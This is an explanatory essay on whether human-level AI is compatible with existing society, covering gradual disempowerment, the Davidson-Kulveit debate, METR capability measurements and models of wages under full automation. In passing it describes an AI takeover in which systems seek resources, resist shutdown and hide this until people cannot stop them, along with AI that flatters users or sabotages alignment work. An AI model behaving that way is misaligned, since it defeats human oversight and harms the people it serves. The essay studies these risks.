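# Is human-level AI compatible with existing human society?

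## What does it mean to say that human-level AI is incompatible with human society?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do practically all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and at a competitive cost. Several writers on AI risk argue that today's economies, states, laws and cultures could not keep serving people once such machines exist. Some think this would happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner told it to. No single text gives a standard version of the argument. Economists, philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners have made different versions of it, and they disagree about how bad the outcome would be, how soon it would come and whether anyone could prevent it.

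The breadth and the cost in that definition both matter. A program that beats everyone at chess doesn't meet it, because the arguments depend on people having no other kind of mental work to move into. A machine that matched a good lawyer but cost more per hour would not put lawyers out of work. The definition doesn't cover manual work. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and some mean more by it than human-level AI. For example, Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an online essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes full AGI as a new species of intelligence more capable than humans.

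Social arrangements are the institutions and customs by which people earn, govern, settle disputes and live together, such as labour markets, property, states, law and culture. In this debate, they serve people when ordinary people can make a living through them and have some say in what happens. People can have one without the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. Readers who could accept the first but not the second will want to know which one an author is predicting.

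### Three claims

The strong claim is that no arrangement that serves people could survive alongside human-level AI. A single counterexample would refute it, such as a country where AI does nearly all the work and no firm or ministry needs people for anything, yet people still have their incomes and votes two generations later. The claim is harder to support. The best evidence would be a pattern of failures with a common cause, for instance if communities that kept people in charge repeatedly lost out to communities that did not.

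The more modest default claim is that existing arrangements would stop serving people unless someone deliberately rebuilt them. Kulveit and colleagues hold roughly this view. They expect human influence to dwindle if nothing changes and know of no concrete plan that would stop this, but they think intervention is still possible and suggest where to start. If a state came to rely on levies on AI companies instead of income tax, and its public schools then deteriorated although no party had campaigned for that, this would support the default claim. It would count against the claim if wages, pensions and courts went on protecting people through the same change, under laws that parliaments had passed decades earlier.

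The transition claim is that society's arrangements could adapt to AI, but not as fast as AI is arriving. If AI took over most routine office work within three years, it would be evidence for the claim if the former clerks ran out of savings while the legislature was still debating income support, and evidence against it if a support programme reached most of them in time.

The strong claim implies that today's arrangements would fail if left alone, but it contradicts the transition claim, under which a workable arrangement exists and the only problem is too little time to reach it. The claims also lead to different advice: never build the machines, rebuild the institutions first, or slow down. Authors do not always keep to one claim. Keep The Future Human comes close to the strong claim, arguing that even a perfectly loyal AGI would leave "enormous problems", but the same chapter accepts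 that humanity might adapt to many of them, "but only with much more time".

### Why obedient machines would be enough

Most AI safety research aims to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what the people it answers to want. But most versions of the incompatibility claim apply even to well-aligned systems, so better alignment would not resolve them. Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims department with an AI system that follows every instruction, cheats nobody and never resists being switched off. The system is perfectly aligned with the company, but the four hundred people it replaced no longer have anything the company needs. Better alignment would, if anything, make the replacement more attractive, since an employer has little reason to replace a dependable clerk with an unreliable machine.

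Keep The Future Human applies the same reasoning to the safeguards in AI companies' products. A safeguard can make a system refuse to help build a bomb, but it cannot prevent mass unemployment or the concentration of power, because those follow from uses that the companies permit and profit from. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well. They argue that economies and states tend to serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, a tendency they call implicit alignment. They call the loss of human influence through many ordinary decisions to replace people, without a sudden seizure of power, gradual disempowerment.

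Alignment still matters, but the argument shows that it is not sufficient. The insurance example depends on the machine working for the company while the clerks have nothing comparable. If each clerk had an equally capable system to bargain, read the small print and organise with the others, their position would be less hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues themselves include AI delegates that advocate for people among their proposals. How much alignment helps depends on whom the machines work for, and on whether ordinary people could afford machines as good as those of their employers and governments.

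### The contrast with a sudden takeover

The older and better-known picture of AI danger is a takeover, in which an AI system ends up with goals its makers did not intend. Money, computing power and freedom from being shut down are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to pursue them, and to hide that it was doing so while people could still stop it. Once it became too capable for people to stop, it would act, and they would abruptly lose control.

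The takeover story requires a misaligned machine and usually a jump in capability. The slow story requires only that firms, ministries and customers each choose the cheaper or better option, and there may be no moment when anyone could say that control had passed. The remedies therefore differ. A reliable method for making AI systems obedient would do much to prevent a takeover but would not change the insurance clerks' situation.

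Takeover is still a worry. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted the researcher Ajeya Cotra as expecting that AI systems that emerged from a loop of self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Takeover and voluntary handover could also happen together. *Keep The Future Human* expects people to hand over some control because AI advice is good, and uncontrolled systems to take more. *AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that AI commentators were arguing in late November 2026 over whether anyone could build very powerful AI without handing power over to it, and whether that was a reason not to build it.

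### Four properties that carry the arguments

Whichever claim they defend, authors usually rely on the same four properties of AI: it can substitute for people in nearly all tasks, its owners can copy it, it can run faster than people, and it is somebody's property.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or washing clothes, and people moved into the work around them. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the calculator. It did the arithmetic, but someone still had to understand which sums to do and why. A system that also handles that understanding leaves no obvious next job for people. Copying also removes the scarcity that protects skilled workers. An engineer takes years to train and can't be duplicated, but a firm with one AI system that can do her job can run as many copies as its computing capacity allows.

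Speed mostly affects supervision. A system that works without rest and many times faster than a human makes more decisions than anyone can check, and Keep The Future Human asks at what point a chief executive with such an adviser would only click "yes, go ahead". Ownership means that an AI system's earnings go to its owner, whereas a human worker receives a wage and can spend it, save it or strike for more. Ownership is the least certain of the four properties, since Kulveit and colleagues allow that some AI systems might in effect come to own themselves, in which case their former owners would have lost influence too.

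The properties matter in combination. A few thousand brilliant machines that nobody could copy might change a country about as much as a few thousand brilliant immigrants do. If the machines ran at human speed, people could at least check their work.

### From Butler to 2025

In 1863 Samuel Butler predicted in a newspaper essay, "Darwin among the Machines", that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1950 that workers who competed with automatic machines would be competing with slave labour. In 1951 Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in a passage that Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human quotes. Nick Bostrom described in 2002 how evolutionary pressure might slowly wear away human values, but his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made sudden takeover the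 standard picture. Others continued to write about gradual change, and Kulveit and colleagues count several of them as forerunners. Of these, Robin Hanson imagined in a 2016 book an economy of uploaded minds too fast for ordinary people to compete in. Korinek and Stiglitz asked in 2018 whether AI could make basic necessities unaffordable, and Paul Christiano wrote in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described automated companies that trade mostly with one another and lose any reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues drew this work together in January 2025, and Aguirre's essay followed within months.

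### How close AI systems are in late 2026

No system available in late 2026 fits the definition of human-level AI. How far they fall short depends on the measure, and the best-known one is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR gives each system a set of tasks and records, or estimates, how long skilled people need for them. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to each system's results,

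$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which the curve crosses one half, that is, $t_{50} = e^{a/b}$. A horizon of four hours therefore means even odds on a task that would take a person four hours. It says nothing about how long the machine runs.

In METR's original data, from March 2025, the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time as four months. The measurements are uncertain for long tasks, though. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,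 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution about any straight line drawn through the doublings. METR's own update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

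AI research gets the closest attention because systems that could do it might speed up everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The share varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind that model and its predecessor, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно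 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examining internal data. They found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees with the best internal model put their own productivity at about twelve times what it would be without AI. Since the pace of progress only about doubled, either the employees overestimate their productivity or something other than their own output limits the pace.

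Most of the counter-evidence comes from ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, where the OpenAI figure includes an adjustment that favours the AI. Estimates that extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times higher. Some of that gap arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular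 field can be up to ten times faster. Task length also depends on the success rate required, and the same OpenAI agents succeed close to half the time on tasks of two to four hours. The 80% threshold is probably the relevant one for a firm deciding whether it can do without a person.

Outsiders can check little of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that information about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the one outside study with deep access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers without the redacted pages therefore have no good way to choose between two views of the speed-up. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think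 that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it, while METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not.

Forecasters disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. The date matters most to the transition claim, since the strong and default claims would be just as true or false if it arrived in 2060. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones, which collected both statements, reports that most people who share such fears still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Naam, looking at the same companies, sees a gap between forecast and reality that widens every month.

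## Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed protects people more than their votes do. Jan Kulveit wrote the 2025 paper with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, and they make their case in six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape people's lives, and at present they mostly produce outcomes that people want. Nothing guarantees this.
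2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act on them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The same systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
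5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they all drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. The authors call this an existential catastrophe, and for them a permanent loss of influence is enough to earn the name.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

People exercise explicit control when they try to change what an institution does, for example by voting out a government or leaving a bank. Implicit alignment doesn't require them to intend any change. Suppose a city runs its buses badly. Residents can vote the mayor out, but long before the election, local employers may complain that their staff arrive late. The city may then fix the timetable because it depends on those employers' taxes, and residents get better buses without having campaigned for them.

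Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because they have never seen a society without it. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described its effect to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Explicit control also depends on this influence. A boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold, and most people get their money from work. An election result takes effect because clerks, police officers and soldiers act on it, and they can refuse an outrageous order.

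The claim that institutions serve people only because they need them doesn't fit history very well. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers badly and treated them atrociously, so being needed protects people only if they can also quit, strike, leave or refuse to fight. Pensioners and people with severe disabilities often do no paid work, and many states support them anyway. A defender of the claim could answer that today's workers fund pensions and vote for them because they expect to grow old, so pensioners still depend on other people being useful. That may be right, but it can't be tested because there has never been a society in which no one was useful.

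The argument can survive these cases because it doesn't require need to be the only reason institutions serve people. It requires only that votes, property and sympathy would not keep institutions serving people they no longer needed. Critics have to show that at least one of the three would.

### How competition removes the managers

Suppose a company called Marlow Fruit buys from growers and sells to supermarkets. It has sales of £100 million a year and makes £3 million in profit. Forty managers approve its contracts, at a total cost of £2 million a year. Three rivals of the same size let AI systems agree contracts without human approval.

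The rivals save the £2 million, so they can cut prices by 2% and make the same profit as before. If Marlow matches the cut and keeps its managers, its profit falls to £1 million. The delay may hurt Marlow more. A grower with a lorry full of ripe strawberries gets an answer from a rival within a minute and from Marlow after lunch, so Marlow ends up with the fruit its rivals turned down.

Marlow's directors like their managers and don't want to lose them. They let the AI system agree contracts under £10,000, then under £100,000. After that, the managers only review a monthly sample. Two years later, the few managers who remain sign reports on decisions they could not reconstruct. The AI system has done what the directors told it. If the directors had refused to delegate these decisions, Marlow would have shrunk, the managers would have lost their jobs anyway, and rivals would have run the fruit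 trade.

The story assumes that human approval costs something, that customers care about the cost, and that no rule can bind all the competitors. A law that required a human signature on large contracts would put the four firms back on equal terms, at least until a foreign supplier undercut them. The same reasoning applies to competing governments, except that they have no parliament above them to pass such a law.

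People may also lose influence before anyone loses a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. The loss of influence would begin if those teams won business even though their output reflected human values less well than purely human work did. At Marlow, this would be the stage when a manager approves whatever the assistant has drafted.

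But Marlow's rivals still have human shareholders, who receive the profits. The example shows people losing control of decisions without losing ownership. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes setting out his objections, the AI researcher Tom Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, since an owner can let them trade unsupervised and still collect the proceeds. To show that the competitive mechanism would disempower everyone, its defenders need a further reason why nominal owners would lose control of what they own.

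### From the economy to politics and culture

The paper's answer is that losses in one part of society spread to the rest. Suppose most trades change as the fruit trade did. The treasury then collects more tax from AI companies than from employees, so ministers listen more closely to the companies. The companies ask parliament to repeal the human-signature law. AI systems, which by then produce most news feeds and films, portray the signature as a quaint custom. Parliament repeals the law to little protest, and another group of firms dismisses its managers.

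Attempts to repair the damage can have a similar effect. In his reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit argues against two proposed remedies for lost wages: having everyone own shares across the whole market, and having the state tax AI. Such a portfolio is hard to assemble while technology is transforming the economy, and people may have little say over money collected in their name. Both remedies also make people depend more on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asks why the dependence would grow, since property already relies completely on the state. Duvenaud answers that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

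Davidson's larger objection is that links between the economy, culture and government could just as well preserve people's position, because people start out with the money and money gives them influence over the other two. Krueger replies that the economy and culture could also go wrong together. He worries most about a case in which the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible wins the public debate. Davidson concedes that ordinary competition could spread such an idea even while people stayed rich.

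Suppose, using invented numbers, that people lose 10% of their economic influence, that each economic loss causes a political loss half as large, and that each political loss causes an economic loss half as large. The economic losses are then 10%, 2.5%, 0.6% and so on, for a total of about 13%. If each loss caused an equal or larger one elsewhere, the process would not stop by itself. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on either strong feedback or steady outside pressure, which continued automation could supply. Their argument is qualitative, and they estimate neither. Critics' arguments depend on weak feedback or on people resisting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

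Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, to come before absolute disempowerment. He told Wiblin that services would probably become cheap and good at first, and that people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while a machine economy grew around them. The danger would come once that economy had doubled enough times that land or energy became scarce again, and a family's acre could support a great many AI systems instead. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

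Neither kind of loss has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores people's effective influence from 0 to 1 and treats the chance of losing it permanently as a separate quantity. It uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country that scored 0.2 could still recover if its citizens were able to switch off the AI systems and run the ministries themselves. The existential version of the argument holds only if people have no realistic way to recover.

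### Did institutions serve people before AI?

Some critics reject the first step, that economies and governments now do roughly what people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Another critic points out that a majority of voters today could not reliably get a particular company to shut down a particular data centre, and sees little new in the argument.

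Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't mean existing institutions are just or satisfy everybody. They claim only that there is some alignment to lose, which is hard to deny in countries with clean water and courts that sometimes rule against the government. The finding by Gilens and Page slightly supports their argument. If majorities have so little independent influence through politics and still live fairly well, there must be some reason besides the vote. It could be their usefulness as workers. It could also be that rich and ordinary citizens often want the same things, as Gilens and Page noted, and AI would not obviously change that.

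Existing dysfunction also makes repair harder. If legislatures already fail to correct problems that most voters recognise, it is optimistic to expect them to manage one that develops faster and is less familiar. Sceptics of this pessimism reasonably ask how such dysfunctional societies became so prosperous.

### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are cases of either misalignment, where AI systems serve people badly, or concentration of human power, where they serve a few people very well. He accepts that most citizens could lose influence without anyone plotting a coup, simply because firms and states stop needing them, and he considers this a serious risk. But he doubts that heads of state and the owners of AI companies would lose control too if their AI systems were truthful and loyal. He guesses that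 this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replies that his argument does not require misalignment if "aligned" means doing what the developer wants and handling conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that the argument does require misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, because such a system would by definition not let people lose control.

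Davidson says he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment even under the modest definition. Kulveit then asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they have no real part in making. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and both citizens and the state apparatus would resist that. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' instructions. He also asks why systems loyal to the state would ignore its formal duty to protect its people.

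Kulveit's answer rests on his view that the person nominally in charge of a large company or state often serves it more than they control it. A chief executive who put customers' welfare ahead of growth might soon lose the job, so an AI system trained to support "the company" could learn to support growth. Davidson's argument instead depends on the premise that leaders can and will redirect the institution when their own position is at stake. Both premises have some support in ordinary business, where boards do dismiss chief executives and founders sometimes overrule their boards.

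Krueger expects that making AI systems safe will greatly reduce their performance, so a company might know how to build an aligned system and still deploy a misaligned one to keep up with competitors that had done so. More technical research would not prevent this, since the company would already know how to build an aligned one. Krueger also fears that some people would knowingly build power-seeking systems and give them power.

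Davidson's own attempt at the best case for the paper resembles this. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt the companies' models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve their users either. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and sellers quietly stop offering the more truthful kind. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, including successionism, the view that AI ought to inherit the world from humanity. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give their owner less than 1% of the value they produce and divert the rest to purposes no human cares about.

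He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he doubts the situation would last. Millions of highly capable AI systems could work on alignment for years as the scenario unfolded. If they started out fairly well aligned, they would probably improve it, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. The gradual scenario requires misalignment that stays bad enough to ruin people but mild enough that nobody is hiding it.

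Duvenaud told Wiblin that the future he considers most likely involves both dangers, with people going some way towards gradual disempowerment before alignment fails or a much faster takeover intervenes. He put the probability that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80%, but this estimate covers both dangers, so we can infer little from it about how much harm obedient machines would do.

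### If everyone had a loyal AI

Other commenters on the paper argue that the risk would no longer be existential if each AI system faithfully served an individual person. People would ask their systems where a proposed arrangement would lead and reject any that would leave them powerless. Shareholders and ministers would have their own AI representatives. Even if many people ignored good advice, those who took it would keep their share of the world's resources.

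The last point rests on an idea known as strategy-stealing: whatever plan an uncontrolled AI system might use to gain influence, a person with an equally capable and loyal system can copy. Paul Christiano illustrated the limits of the idea with a case in which uncontrolled AI holds 1% of the world's resources and people hold 99%. The AI devotes everything to gaining long-term influence, and people devote a tenth of what they have. The AI's share of the total effort is then

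$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1 \times 99} \approx 9\%.$$

People lose far more than their starting position would suggest, but the loss happens once and leaves them with most of the influence.

A defender of the paper answered with an example of two teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but adds that its human members must remain in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be Team A, and its humans will no longer be running it. The critic replied that a loyal system could pursue power for Team B just as hard and let its members decide later how to use it. Keeping them alive and in nominal charge in the meantime would take very few resources.

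In the critic's version the costs appear when alignment is unsolved. Suppose one company's lead over the other is equally likely to fall anywhere between minus three and plus three months, and the careful company spends one month on safety work that has an even chance of succeeding. It stays ahead if its lead was more than one month, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning with an aligned system is

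$$\frac{3-1}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6},$$

compared with one half if it had no delay and no alignment problem. That is a heavy penalty, but the careful company pays it once. The defenders need the penalty to recur, because a small handicap that returns every year will eventually ruin a competitor and a single large one may not.

They also question the advice. Duvenaud asks under Davidson's post why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers or listen to them. He cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who calls the pattern "conservation of wisdom", meaning that an AI system that follows an unwise person's preferences won't necessarily make that person wiser. Davidson replies that AI advisers seem more likely to warn people adequately about a risk of everyone dying than about a future that falls far short of what was possible. Also, if AI systems can do the equivalent of a board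 meeting in seconds, a firm that waits a day for its directors to consider the advice is in Marlow's position again.

The commenters who make this case do not claim that it should reassure most people. One of them estimates that feeding everybody costs only about 1% of world output, which a rich elite could easily afford, but expects that nearly everyone could still lose their job and their political influence. His opponent pointed out that people need more than food, and that keeping them as comfortable as they are today would take closer to all of present output. Loyal personal AI would remove the existential part of the risk only if enough people had it, listened to it and controlled something valuable. Much less would have to be true for at least a few humans to stay in charge.

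### Why the powerful might not stop it

If presidents and chief executives were themselves in danger, they would have strong reason to act, and they are few enough to meet in one room. Davidson thinks they could probably agree, since they would deal with one another repeatedly and AI could help them negotiate. He compares their situation to the repeated prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

Suppose two governments each decide every year whether to keep people in charge of their armed forces. If both do, each gains 3. If one hands command to AI, it gains 5 that year. After that both hand over command, and each gains 1 a year. Let $\delta$ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping people in charge is the better choice when

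$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion is general. Rivals can cooperate out of self-interest if they care enough about the future, notice cheating in time and can survive being cheated once.

Davidson's reasons why elites might fail cast doubt on whether those conditions would hold. One country's AI cannot confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting the other AI's code and training data, and the other country may refuse because the inspection would expose its secrets. Hundreds of people may have to agree, and some are bitter enemies who would turn down a deal that benefits both sides. The threat to them would be a distant future spent on things they don't value, rather than death.

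Krueger adds that leaders may not care enough about that future. A ruler might happily accept a century of wealth and power followed by rule by machines, and once some rulers make that choice, the others have to match their short-term strength to survive. He also points to a bargaining problem. In the example both sides gain equally from cooperation, but a real agreement might be worth 4 to one government and 2 to the other, or the reverse. Both governments would do better under either agreement than with the 1 each gets without one, but they could still fail to agree on which to adopt.

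The English landed aristocracy is a partial precedent, which Duvenaud described to Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs personally, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. By his account they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for ruin. His other example, kings who became figureheads, drew an objection under Davidson's post that the English crown lost much of its power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

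Elites coordinate on some matters and fail on others, so their general record doesn't show whether they would coordinate against this threat. Davidson's argument holds only if they recognise the threat, care about it and trust one another's promises. His opponents need only one of those conditions to fail, so their premise is easier to satisfy, provided that competition would disempower elites along with everyone else.

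### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson argues that people should have time to respond to gradual disempowerment because it is slow. They could watch it happen, understand it better than anyone can today and use AI to help correct it, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may be unstoppable by the time it becomes visible. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

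Duvenaud told Wiblin that institutions have to improve before it becomes obvious that people have nothing left to contribute, because after that nobody will have much reason to listen to people. Marlow's directors could have put their managers back in charge in the first year. By the tenth year, the managers have retired, nobody in the building has ever spoken to a grower, and the bank lends on the assumption that the AI system makes the decisions. Davidson's advice to wait is sound only if the harm becomes apparent while people still have the money, votes and knowledge to reverse it. The long, comfortable early period that Duvenaud expects would make that less likely, because people who are living well have little reason to look for harm.

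## What would happen to incomes if AI could do every job?

Most people live on wages, their own or a relative's. The national income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive apart from labour, such as factories, software and chips. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's share in developed countries at 20 to 40% historically. That leaves 60 to 80% for workers, which economists call the labour share. For the long comfortable period that Duvenaud expects, people would need either wages that hold up despite competition from machines or another source of income.

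### A worker's price in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if computers could do all valuable work. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. His version of AGI is broader than human-level AI because it includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines. He divides the economy into a long list of types of work, each of which people or compute can do:

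$$X_t(\omega) = L_t(\omega) + \frac{Q_t(\omega)}{\alpha_t(\omega)}$$

Here $X_t(\omega)$ is the amount of work of type $\omega$ done at time $t$, $L_t(\omega)$ is the human labour spent on it, $Q_t(\omega)$ is the compute assigned to it, and $\alpha_t(\omega)$ is the compute needed to match one worker. If matching a bookkeeper takes eight chips, eighty chips add ten bookkeepers' worth of work. If no amount of compute can match the bookkeeper, $\alpha$ is infinite. All the types of work combine into total output, $Y_t = F(\{X_t(\omega)\})$, where $F$ has constant returns to scale, so doubling every type of work doubles output.

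Restrepo then assumes that, for every type of work, $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite and settles at a fixed level above zero, and that total compute, $Q_t$, keeps growing without limit. He applies the first assumption even to therapy and nursing, arguing that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, though the amount needed might be enormous.

He calls work a bottleneck if continued growth requires either more of it or a limitless rise in its price. He lists growing food, producing energy and doing science as likely bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it and a bounded price. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, design, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. Compute ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. If only people did one bottleneck job, that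 job would hold the economy back as the supply of everything else grew, and its price would rise until assigning compute to it became worthwhile. So comparative advantage, the usual reason for expecting trading partners to specialise, doesn't leave any bottleneck job to people alone.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

$$Y_t = A\left(Q_t + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

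where $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most compute-hungry job they can do, and $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A person adds exactly as much as $c_s$ units of compute would, so in a competitive market the wage is $A c_s$. The labour share is the workers' part of the bracket, $\sum_s c_s H_s$, divided by the whole bracket. As $Q_t$ grows, the share tends to zero.

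This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. A hotel might employ human receptionists forever, but only because they cost less than the compute that could replace them. Many of today's jobs could survive this way without their pay ever keeping up with economic growth.

### Eight billion workers

Suppose there are 8 billion identical workers, one unit of compute can replace one worker, and the world has 1 billion units. Workers produce eight ninths of total output, so the labour share is 89%. If compute grows to 8 trillion units, the labour share falls to 8/8,008, or 0.1%. Each worker still earns $A$, because replacing a worker still takes one unit of compute and that unit produces the same output as before. Total output grows about 890-fold, and the increase goes to whoever owns the compute.

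The example also shows how much less the economy comes to depend on workers. If half of them had stopped work at the start, output would have fallen by 44%. At the end, it would fall by 0.05%, which might be too little to notice. Restrepo's title refers to this change, which is the economic version of the loss of leverage that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Suppose next that better software cuts the compute needed to replace a worker to a tenth of a unit. The wage $A c_s$ doesn't change. A worker now saves only a tenth as much compute, but each unit of compute does ten times as much work, so $A$ rises tenfold. The wage buys the same amount of goods as before but only a tenth as much compute, and the labour share falls again, to 0.01%. Restrepo's first premise rules out an endless series of such improvements, but even without that premise, a uniform improvement would not lower real pay.

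Uneven improvement would lower some workers' pay. Suppose translation uses 1% of the world's compute and the compute needed to replace a translator falls tenfold, while every other job stays the same. If the economy needs its types of work in fixed proportions, $A$ rises by only about 1%. Translators' pay drops to roughly a tenth of what it was, and everyone else's rises by about 1%. Translators who could teach instead would lose less, since $c_s$ depends on the best job still open to them. Those who could do nothing else would bear nearly the whole loss.

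### Does average pay rise?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Suppose a representative thousand workers could move to an island without AI and produce as people did before AGI, making 100 each. If they added only 80 each in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output by 20 per worker, and in competitive markets this would already have happened. So they must add at least 100 each in the AI economy, and competitive wages equal what workers add.

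The island argument compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. An accountant with spreadsheets earns more than one with a quill, and the argument guarantees her only the lower pay. In *Discussion*, their comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and they think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

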